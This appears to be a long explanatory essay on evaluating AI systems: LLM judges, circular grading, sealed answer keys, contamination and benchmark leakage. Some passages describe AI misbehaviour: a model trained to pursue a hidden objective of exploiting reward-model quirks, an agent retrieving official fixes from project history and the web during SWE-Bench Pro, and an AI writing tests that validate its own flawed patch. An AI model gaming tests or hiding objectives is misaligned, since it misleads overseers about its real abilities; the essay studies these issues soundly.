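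Checking whether judges agree can still help find bad ones before experts spend time on them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges of an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. The comparison exposed responses that had been cut off and one judge's reports of invented facts that no other judge confirmed. But they say that only independent expert grading can show whether the remaining judges are accurate, and they have not done that yet.

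Lin's two extra answer sheets provide a similar check that takes little effort. A judge that gives marks to an empty page is clearly unusable. But passing this check is little evidence that a judge can spot a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

### Averages, single items and close contests

A judge's average can match people's average even when its individual scores are far off. If physicians give two responses a 5 and a 3, and the judge gives them a 3 and a 5, both average 4. Claude's four matches in Rwanda were matches of averages. An evaluator who only wants a model's average score can tolerate such errors if they don't favour any of the models, but someone deciding whether a particular piece of advice should reach a health worker needs the score for that advice to be accurate.

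High agreement on individual items can also mislead, because most of the items may be easy. A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of 900 easy responses but only 50% of 100 hard ones has an overall agreement of 90.5%. If two strong systems both do well on the easy tasks, the comparison between them depends mostly on the hard ones, where the judge's verdicts may be little better than chance.

Something similar happens to the reliability figure that Lin reports. It is roughly

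reliability = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the answers' real scores and N is the variance that the judges add. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, reliability is 0.95. If the answers are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.043, it is 0.43, although the judges are no less careful than before.

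Lin found almost exactly this. Reliability was about 0.95 on questions with detailed rubrics but 0.47 on questions without a published rubric, which were mostly essays and other free writing. It was lower there because the judges gave all six systems nearly the same marks, not because they disagreed more about a typical answer. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose, and only human markers could settle which. In either case, a reliability of 0.95 measured on a mixture of good and bad answers is weak evidence of how well a judge can rank the best systems.

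GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has this problem on a larger scale. Experts from 44 occupations compare pieces of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan, without knowing whether a person or an AI system produced them. In its 2025 paper introducing the benchmark, OpenAI reported that an automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. Tossing a coin would produce agreement of around 50%, so the grader was about 16 points above chance, roughly three-quarters of the experts' 21. OpenAI described the grader as less reliable than the experts and did not use it to replace them. The 66% is also an average over many systems, so it doesn't show how well the grader separates the best two.

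### Which tasks can a judge take over?

The broadest recent evidence comes from Omar and colleagues, who tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Their test is a successor to the Alternative Annotator Test, designed for datasets where different people graded different items. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance, the mixed group's agreement must stay above 0.89.

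With step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

One dataset, made up of photographs whose correct labels are known, allowed a check on whether passing means labeling accurately. People label these photographs with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

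Passing the test means much less when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Five of their datasets are below 0.2, and all five record people's preferences among AI-generated images, videos or speech. Replacing a person on these datasets may do no harm, but only because one more person's opinion would have added little.

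The table sets out what these studies support for different kinds of task.

| Task | What the evidence supports | Judges tested |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with an official answer | Using a cheap judge instead of an expensive one; no comparison with human markers | GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models (Lin) |
| Simple labels, such as whether a restaurant review is positive | Replacing a human grader; every judge passed | Up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 (Omar and colleagues) |
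| School essays scored with a rubric | Replacing untrained graders, but not experts | GPT-4.1 and older, since overtaken (Dev and colleagues) |
| Medical advice that depends on local knowledge | Screening before physicians grade | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others, since overtaken (Williams and colleagues) |
| Professional work, compared in pairs | Rough estimates, with experts still grading | OpenAI's 2025 grader, since overtaken |

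Some of the older negative results may be out of date. In 2025, no model passed the Alternative Annotator Test on SummEval without examples in the prompt. In the newer study, agreement on that dataset rose from 0.60 to 0.65 when a rating from Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of three human ratings.

But newer and larger models can be worse judges. On a dataset about persuasion, people's agreement with each other was 0.31. It fell to 0.18 when a small open model from 2025 replaced one of them, and to 0.06 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90, but agreement fell to 0.61 or lower with every judge. Evaluators therefore have to test a judge on each new task, which in most of these datasets took about 100 items that several people had already graded.

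## When does automated grading become circular?

Automated grading becomes circular when the system being graded has learned the judge's preferences. The system will have learned the judge's mistakes too, and the judge will not mark those down, so the score can rise without any improvement in quality. This can happen even if the judge agreed well with people on 100 test items.

The connection can arise in at least five ways. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of pitfalls in evaluating search systems with language models, describes versions of all five.

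| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| A model grades its own kind of text | A company has its chatbot's own model choose between the chatbot's answers and a rival's |
| The grader is also a part of the tested system | A search engine sorts its results with the judge that will later grade them |
| A model writes the answer key | A model lists the facts a good report should contain, and reports by the same model tend to contain them |
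| The developer trains the system on the grader's verdicts | A coaching chatbot earns rewards for high marks from a judge, and the developer then cites the judge's marks as progress |
| Evaluators validate the judge on labels that a model influenced | People correct a judge's draft grades, and the evaluators count how often the judge agrees with the corrected ones |

Dietz and colleagues warn about training on a judge's verdicts but don't measure a case of it. The closest evidence is from training on people's ratings. *Machine Bullshit* found that a model's ratings rose during such training while its language became more misleading.

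Having people correct an automated judge's draft grades makes the judge look more accurate than it is, though it doesn't raise any system's score. Suppose people who grade unaided agree with the judge on 70 of 100 responses. If they see the judge's grades first and accept 20 of the 30 they would have disputed, agreement rises to 90% even though the judge hasn't improved.

### The UMBRELA experiment

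The most thorough demonstration comes from TREC, a yearly event run by NIST at which research teams test their search systems on the same queries. One of its 2024 tracks dealt with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system has found. In the track's retrieval task, each system returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. People graded passages for 27 of the queries. UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, also graded passages for those 27.

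Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, used these grades to simulate a future in which every search system contains the judge. In the lists from all 75 systems, they moved the passages with the highest UMBRELA grades to the top. They then scored the new lists once with human grades and once with UMBRELA's.

The re-ranked lists were consistently better than the originals according to human grades. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 based on UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 based on human grades.

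The measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards a system for placing relevant passages near the top. If g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ that of the second and so on, then

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

A passage therefore counts in full if it is ranked first, 63% if second, 50% if third and 43% if fourth. The NDCG is the ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, and whoever supplies the grades also determines that order.

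Here is an invented query with four passages, graded from 0 to 3.

| Passage | People's grade | Judge's grade | Original place | Place after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers the query fully | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B: repeats the query's words without answering it | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C: answers part of the query | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D: is about something else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The original list has a DCG of 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.43 = 2.29 when scored with people's grades. The best possible order, with A first and C second, has a DCG of 4.26, so the original list's NDCG is 0.54. Re-ranking raises it to 0.68 because the judge is right to put A and C above D, even though it is badly wrong about B. When scored with the judge's own grades, the same re-ranking raises the NDCG from 0.68 to 1.00. The second score is guaranteed to be 1.00 because the list is now sorted by those grades.

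Both findings at TREC have this explanation. UMBRELA's grades contained information that the search systems lacked, so using them helped. Once a system has used them, most of what still separates its list from the ideal one is UMBRELA's own errors, and UMBRELA can't detect those. In the original lists an overrated passage could be anywhere. In the re-ranked lists it is near the top for every system that found it. (The scores don't all reach 1.00 because re-ranking can't supply a relevant passage that a system never found.)

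Overrated passages like B may be common. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with TREC's human assessors on two older collections. On a four-point scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than people did, and 5% to 12% lower. Larger models may inflate grades less.

Re-ranking also made it harder to tell which systems were better. Among the top 60 systems, UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked 8% of pairs in opposite orders before re-ranking and 18% after. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

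Circularity may not explain all of that fall. Adding the same final stage to every system makes the systems more alike, and any grader has more trouble ordering similar systems. Among the top 20, which were already close, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, meaning that the share of pairs the judge and people ordered differently rose from about 24% to 28%. With 27 queries and no error bars, a change of that size could be noise. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity, because similarity between systems can't explain why the judge gives near-perfect scores to results that people rate as mediocre.

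One team submitted two entries that used a model judge inside the system, with very different results. In one, the judge re-ranked the track's baseline results, which lifted them from ninth place to fourth by human grades and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's. The team built the other to exploit automatic grading. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o choose among them with a prompt from an earlier study. This entry came fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. A system can therefore gain an undeserved advantage by using a judge that is similar to the official one but not identical.

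### Can the judge replace the assessors?

Upadhyay and colleagues, who created UMBRELA, had drawn a much more favourable conclusion from the same track, that its grades could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform overall. Tau between the automatic and manual rankings of all 75 original systems was 0.89. Having people refine the judge's grades brought the ranking no closer to the manual one, so they saw no obvious benefit in paying for that work. The queries were also new, so the model can't have memorised the grades.

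Their argument is good for the systems they had. Few of those systems contained a judge, and anyone sorting the 75 into strong, middling and weak would have reached nearly the same result without human graders. But researchers mostly reuse a TREC collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, and tau among the top 20 was 0.51. Clarke and Dietz don't report how closely two groups of human graders would agree about the same 20 systems, so it is hard to say how bad that is.

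More correlations like this probably won't settle the dispute. In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 regrade an earlier TREC track and found a tau of 0.86. They still argued strongly against abandoning human assessment, partly because they expected that language models would be grading other language models.

Clarke and Dietz raise an objection that would hold even if tau were higher. A model judge predicts which passages are relevant to a query, just as a search system does. In their view, the judge is therefore only another ranker, and its agreement with people shows that it is a good one. Dietz and colleagues give the example of BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by keywords. If the top ten documents BM25 returned counted as relevant by definition, BM25 would score perfectly, and nobody would accept the result.

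Soboroff (2024) concedes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that human assessors also only predict relevance. Clarke and Dietz argue that people differ from LLMs because search systems exist to serve people, so only a person can say whether a result is useful. Their argument is persuasive for questions of usefulness, but less so for questions of fact, such as whether a patch loses customers.

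### How a model-written key caps the score

Soboroff, a researcher at NIST, objects that no system can measurably outperform the answer key. A response that matches the key exactly gets the maximum score, while a better response loses points wherever it differs from the key. If a model wrote the key, that model's performance is the highest the evaluation can measure.

Suppose a model writes the answer key to 100 questions and gets 90 of them right. A newer system answers all 100 correctly but scores only 90 against that key. A close relative of the model that wrote the key matches it on 98 questions and scores 98, although at most 92 of its answers can be right.

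Answer keys written by people also limit the scores a benchmark can measure, as the errors in FrontierMath did. Soboroff accepts this, and even regards "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error. But a person's key at least records the performance that search systems are meant to reach, while a model's key records what one model could do in one year. That model is probably also a component of some of the tested systems, and better models will lose points where they have improved on it.

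Soboroff himself makes an exception to this argument. A model can write a useful key if it has information that the tested systems lack, for instance from training on human grades for the same queries. This exception covers a lot of ordinary grading. The judges in Lin's examination experiment had the official answers, so they could have graded systems much more capable than themselves.

The ceiling also lasts only until someone corrects the key, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Unlike a stored key, a judge that reads each response may recognise a good answer that it couldn't have produced, just as many people can follow a proof they would never have found.

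### Do judges favour their own text?

Self-preference is the best-known form of circularity, but it is hard to measure because a model that picks its own answer may have written the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other.

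Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, once in each order. The researchers counted how often the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of the comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, picking its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%. A developer who grades a model with itself therefore can't tell in advance whether the score will be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models were often no less biased, so choosing a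 stronger model isn't a dependable remedy. Having the model choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The study's weak point is that model judges decided which answers were equally good. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the judges on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult. That is respectable, but the judges could still share a bias. If GPT-5 and Gemini both overrated Claude's style, for example, the answers they rated equal to Claude's would really be slightly better, and Claude would look biased against itself for correctly choosing them.

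Work on search also suggests that AI judges don't favour text merely because a model wrote it. Yu and colleagues report that Balog and colleagues found no general bias of this kind, even when the judge and the model that wrote the text came from the same family. But Clarke and Dietz quote the same researchers as finding a "clear and substantial" bias towards search systems that rank results with a language model. In search, then, the greater danger may be a system that chooses results the same way the judge does.

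### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A judge from another company can't favour its own text, but it may still make the same mistakes as the tested system. Without an answer key, the judge has to work out the right answer itself, and if it would have given the same wrong answer as the tested system, it will probably mark that answer correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's. The judges then marked the free answers as right or wrong without seeing the official answers.

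The measure of similarity works like kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance comes from the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same answer about 64% of the time, nearly always the right one. If they instead give the same answer 82% of the time, their similarity is (0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

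All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

A judge's false-pass rate is higher for systems whose mistakes it shares more often. Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer but only those wrong answers it would have given itself. If it shares 60% of one system's mistakes and 20% of the other's, it will score them at 88% and 76%. The judge in Datacurve's audit of coding benchmarks was open to the same kind of error.

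In a separate analysis of 130 models from 2024 or earlier, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If newer models follow the same pattern, a panel of several strong judges offers less protection than its size suggests. The result is a correlation, though, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

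### Is model judging circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that when one language model judges another, the justification is "circular by construction", and that better models can't fix this.

Their argument is about AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. It assumes that the program treats the agent's statements and the tools' results as interchangeable, that the program accepts every tool result as an observation, and that statements written by a language model can influence how firmly the program asserts a claim. Suppose an agent labels a task risky and calls a "risk expert" tool, which is really a second language model. If the second model gives the same label, the program records the reply as an observation and asserts the claim more firmly, although nobody has looked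 at the task. In their view, the same thing happens when a model judge approves a model's answer.

Circularity is a fair criticism of programs that treat a second model's opinion as a measurement, but that opinion can still be informative. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of the answers the judge accepts, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 87% are right. If the judge shared all of the system's mistakes, it would accept everything, and the figure would stay at 60%. Both judges are language models, but they differ in how many of the system's mistakes they share, which researchers can measure.

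The UMBRELA experiment also counts against the strong claim, because its grades improved the search results by people's standards, which they could not have done if they carried no information about relevance. If grading were circular whenever the grader and the graded were the same kind of thing, it would also be circular for a teacher to mark a pupil's essay, since both are people.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and they present their result as a consequence of their assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a program where one of those assumptions fails. They allow that some tools, such as database queries and sensors, provide observations, and that fixed computations on those observations are legitimate too. Their argument still supports the more modest point that a judge's approval is evidence only once someone has found out how often such approvals are right.

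### Where can independent evidence come from?

To avoid circular grading, an evaluator might base the answer key on source documents or have a different family of models write it. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries both for grading long written reports. Its program writes answer keys from news documents, using a language model to summarise each document and turn the summary into questions with short answers. The program then merges duplicates and keeps the 20 best questions on each topic. Another program, also based on a language model, scores a report by the share of the questions it answers.

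The researchers made one set of keys with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another with Meta's Llama, and used each to rank 59 systems from a 2025 TREC track. They compared each ranking with the one from human-written questions. Tau was 0.734 for Claude's keys and 0.319 for Llama's, so about 13% of the pairs of systems were in the opposite order with Claude's keys and 34% with Llama's.

Ten of the 59 systems used a report writer built on Llama that generates questions and answers of this kind for its own use. When graded with Llama's keys, these ten scored much higher than their results on the human-written questions justified. Llama's questions were well formed and grounded in the documents, but that did not prevent the inflated scores. The documents could show that an answer was true, but not which of the many true facts a good report should mention. Llama chose those facts for the keys, and the ten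 systems had probably chosen theirs in much the same way.

Changing the model family avoided the inflation here, but Li and colleagues expect it to return if the report writer ran on Claude, so this protection works only if the evaluator knows which models the tested systems use. The advantage of Claude's keys also shrank against a stricter standard, in which people both wrote the questions and graded the reports. Tau was then 0.505 for either model's keys, and Claude's did better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, by 0.383 to 0.287. Claude may also write better questions than Llama, which would account for some of its lead in the first comparison.

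Running code is more independent than either. When the maintainer counts the customers in her exported file, the number doesn't depend on any model's judgment. The same is true of exact matching and proof checking. A mechanical grader therefore avoids circularity as long as its answer key doesn't come from the tested system or related models. The original developers' tests in SWE-bench meet that condition, and so does a formal statement that a mathematician wrote or carefully checked.

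Grading becomes circular again when a model writes the answer key, no matter how mechanical the grader is. For example, if a model mistranslates an open problem into Lean, a similar model attempting the proof may misread the statement in the same way and give no sign that it is proving the wrong claim.

The same can happen with the invoicing program if the AI system that repairs it also writes the new tests. Suppose the system reads in a bug report that the export crashes when a customer has no name, and concludes that such customers don't belong in the file. Its patch skips them. Its test exports three customers, one of them nameless, and checks that the file has two rows. The patch passes on every run and every machine. Each run is good evidence that the file has two rows, but the only support for the claim that it should have two is the system's reading of the bug report.

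## Can the ground truth be sealed, and what does sealing guarantee?

The AI system wrote both the patch and the new test for the invoicing program, so its misreading of the bug report also determined what the test counted as correct. The team could have avoided this by deciding in advance how many rows a correct export has and keeping that number from the system. Sealing the ground truth means doing this in a way that outsiders can check, or at least have some reason to trust.

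A completely sealed answer key is fixed, hidden and tamper-evident. It is fixed if it exists before the first response, hidden if neither the tested system nor the people who train and prompt it can see it until the responses are in, and tamper-evident if nobody can change it without others noticing. A method can provide some of these properties without the others. For example, locking the answers in a drawer hides them, but the drawer's owner can still rewrite them. Answers printed in yesterday's newspaper are fixed and tamper-evident, but anyone can read them.

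| Method | Fixed before the responses? | Hidden from the tested system? | Tamper-evident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set behind a scoring service | On the evaluator's word | Mostly, though model providers receive the tasks | No |
| Published hash of the answers | Yes, if the date of publication is certain | Only if the evaluator keeps the file secret | Yes |
| Encrypted answers, released later | Yes, if the date of publication is certain | Only if the evaluator keeps the password secret | Mostly |
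| Events that have not happened yet | The question is fixed, but the answer doesn't exist yet | Yes, from everybody | Yes, if a public record settles the answer |
| Facts that the testers planted | Yes | Only if the testers keep quiet | Only if they also publish a hash |

### A private test behind a scoring service

The simplest method is to keep the test private and publish only the scores. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, divides its tasks into three groups. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models and the private ones, which very few people can see, to decide its prize competition. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks for evaluation, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

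The middle group is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to a company's servers to test its model. ARC Prize doesn't send the answers, but people can solve these puzzles, so a company that kept copies could work out the answers and train on them. ARC Prize requires each provider to agree to keep no data. It also leaves web search off, since a search query could leak a puzzle. It accepts that some puzzles may still leak over time, and releases a new version of the test about once a year so that the newest puzzles have had little exposure.

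ARC Prize also checks scores for signs that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. Developers can fit a system to the public puzzles, which tends to raise its public score above its semi-private one. If that gap narrows over the years, there may have been a leak. This is weak evidence, because the gap also narrows when systems approach full marks on both sets.

The other two properties depend on trust. An outsider can't tell whether ARC Prize replaced a puzzle after seeing a model's answers. Three outside academics review its testing policy, but not every result. If ARC Prize published a hash of the hidden set, it could prove after retiring the set that nothing had changed.

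### How a published hash works

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to reconstruct a long random file from its code. So an evaluator can publish the code of an answer key without revealing the key.

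Suppose the invoicing team wants to test whether AI systems can work out how many customers in a messy database have no name. The right answer is 3. Publishing the hash of "3" alone would be a mistake, because anyone could find the answer by hashing 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches. The published hash begins with 4e074085. The hash of "2" begins with d4735e3a, which rules out 2, and the next guess, 3, matches. An ordinary computer could try every number up to a million within seconds.

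The team therefore adds a long random string to the answer before hashing it:

1. The team writes a file that contains the answer and 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.
2. It computes the hash of the file and publishes it somewhere that records the date and that the team can't edit.
3. The AI systems give their answers.
4. The team publishes the file, including the random characters.
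5. Anyone who doubts the team hashes the file and compares the code with the one from step 2.

If the codes match, the team's answer was 3 all along, because changing it to 2 would have produced a different code. Before step 4, nobody can check a guess at the answer without also guessing the random characters. There are 16³² possible strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and a computer trying a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to get through them.

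The evaluator can still cheat when the answers are sealed. A team could publish two hashes, one for a file with the answer 3 and one for a file with the answer 2, and later open whichever suited it. It could also never open the file. To prevent this, the team should name one hash as the official one and commit to a date for opening the file. The file should also contain the grading rule, such as the test code or the model judge's prompt. Otherwise, the team could change what counts as matching the answers. If each question has its own file and random string, the team can open one disputed answer without revealing the rest.

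The hash can't show that the answer stayed hidden. If someone on the team told a developer that the answer was 3, the hashes would still match.

### First Proof

An evaluator can also publish the answers in encrypted form, so that everyone has the file but nobody can read it without a password. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used this method in *First Proof* to test whether AI systems can do research mathematics on their own. The eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own work. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared anywhere. The group posted the encrypted answers online, then released them unencrypted on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions.

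Anyone who saves an encrypted answer file can later open it with the password and check that it matches the released answers. This is slightly weaker than checking against a hash, because some encryption methods could let a determined cheater prepare a file that opens into different texts with different passwords.

The questions had already been exposed to some extent, because the mathematicians had tested about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI to choose them. They had turned off data sharing for training, but they reported that Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

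Nobody officially graded this first batch. A correct proof may look nothing like the author's, so comparing it with the sealed answer doesn't settle whether it is right. The organisers left the grading to informal discussion. *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best AI answers they had obtained, to help experts assess others. OpenAI published its own attempts in *First Proof submissions*, and in some cases people chose the best of several. OpenAI revised its view of its proof for the second problem after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

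The organisers took over both the testing and the grading in the next two batches.

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who graded the proofs | Nobody officially | About 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
| What counted as a pass | Informal consensus | At most minor revisions needed | An average of at least 0.5 for correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
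| Problems that at least one system solved | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the more careful procedure. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider had agreed to keep no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organisers left it out of the preliminary tests, but they included it in the final test. They gave the AI systems' solutions random animal names, and two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it.

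One system correctly solved a problem about random differential equations using a different approach from the sealed proof. A grader that only compared the two proofs could have marked it wrong. So First Proof seals the answers but still involves people in grading.

The grading rule was less firmly fixed than the answers, because the organisers settled part of it after the responses existed. A response passed or failed depending on whether it needed minor or major revisions, and some referees asked how to tell the two apart. The organisers told them that a mathematical error needs only a minor revision if the referee is confident that an expert could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. This test is sensible, and the referees couldn't have applied it to favour a particular system because they didn't know which system had produced which response.

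Hiding an answer also doesn't hide similar published results. One problem, contributed by Richard Schwartz, was a variation on a conjecture about Möbius bands that he had already proved in a published paper. He had changed the setting so that nobody could use the published result directly. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his earlier proof, and several solutions reused its terminology and even its labels without citing it. Translating the proof takes some skill, and Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his paper could do it fairly quickly. He thought someone who didn't know the paper might need years to solve the problem.

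### Answers that nobody has yet

Nobody can leak the result of next month's election. ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that are still undecided. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

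In a forecasting test, the evaluator has to seal the responses instead of the answers. A developer who could edit forecasts after the event could score perfectly, so the evaluator must record every forecast with a date beforehand. The evaluator also has to specify exactly what will settle each question. A question about the unemployment figure in a named official release leaves very little room for argument, unlike "Will the economy improve?"

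Past events don't have this protection. If an evaluator asks a model to "predict" last year's election, the result may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it in a search.

Forecasting tests are slow, because a question about next year takes a year to grade. They also need many questions, since events that a good forecaster calls 80% likely still don't happen one time in five. For some questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shortens the wait by comparing forecasts with the current market price while the event is undecided. That price reflects other people's opinions, so a system can do well by agreeing with them. Forecasting also covers only questions about the future, so it can't show whether a system writes good patches.

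### Facts that the testers planted

Testers can also know an answer because they made it true. If the invoicing team builds a list of 212 customer records and deletes the names from three of the records, it knows without asking an expert that a correct export still has 212 rows.

Normally nobody knows for certain what objective a language model has, so there is no answer key for grading an investigation of it. To create one, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal. The objective was to exploit the quirks of reward models, which score responses during training. One supposed quirk was that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

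Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. By design, the training data included documents that described the quirks, so the successful teams had access to useful clues.

A planted fact is certain only if the planting worked. Anyone can check whether an exported list contains three customers without names, but a model trained towards an objective might learn something narrower, such as adding chocolate to recipes and nothing else. The researchers checked for this and found that the model also exploited quirks it had read about but never practised exploiting. It remains uncertain whether an objective that arises by accident would be as easy to find as one planted deliberately.

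### When the model has already seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports, has always been public. Its tasks, fixes and tests come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. The answer key is fixed and anyone can notice a change to it, but a model may have read it long before being evaluated.

In the same 2026 analysis that found faulty tests, OpenAI looked for signs of this contamination. The first clue was that its own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

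OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had up to 15 turns to draw details out of each model. One model judge graded how much task-specific information each model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't supplied it. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the official fix or the wording of the task. Gemini could give the details of the fix, including the line numbers, from only a task's identification number.

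This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, partly because they know details that the tests require and the task description omits. Overly strict tests therefore give contaminated models an advantage, because a model that remembers the original function name will pass them.

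Developers can try to keep test material out of training by filtering for a canary string, a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files for this purpose. But the filter misses a bug fix that was public years before anyone built the benchmark, because the original doesn't contain the string.

### When the answers are within reach during the test

An agent may also find the answer while it works. Coding benchmarks usually give the agent a copy of the project, and the history in that copy can include later changes, such as the official fix. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix online.

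Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tested the effect of sealing on SWE-Bench Pro. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a summary of Cursor's 25 June report by the software vendor Hyrax, Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% with access to the project history and the web. The score fell to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. Cursor also built an agent to read the records of the model's attempts, which classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving the fix instead of working it out.

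Retrieving the fix often seems to have made no difference to the result. If 63% of the successes involved retrieval, the model retrieved a fix on about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. So it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix, and looked it up because that was easier. The 14 points may also include tasks where the model needed the web for legitimate reasons, such as reading documentation. But closing off the history doesn't remove fixes that the model remembers from training, so 73.0% may still be too high.

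Cursor has a commercial interest in finding that a rival's score is inflated, because it sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and advertises it with benchmark comparisons against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Hyrax reports that Composer 2.5's score dropped similarly, which makes the finding more believable, since Cursor had less reason to publish a drop in its own model's score.

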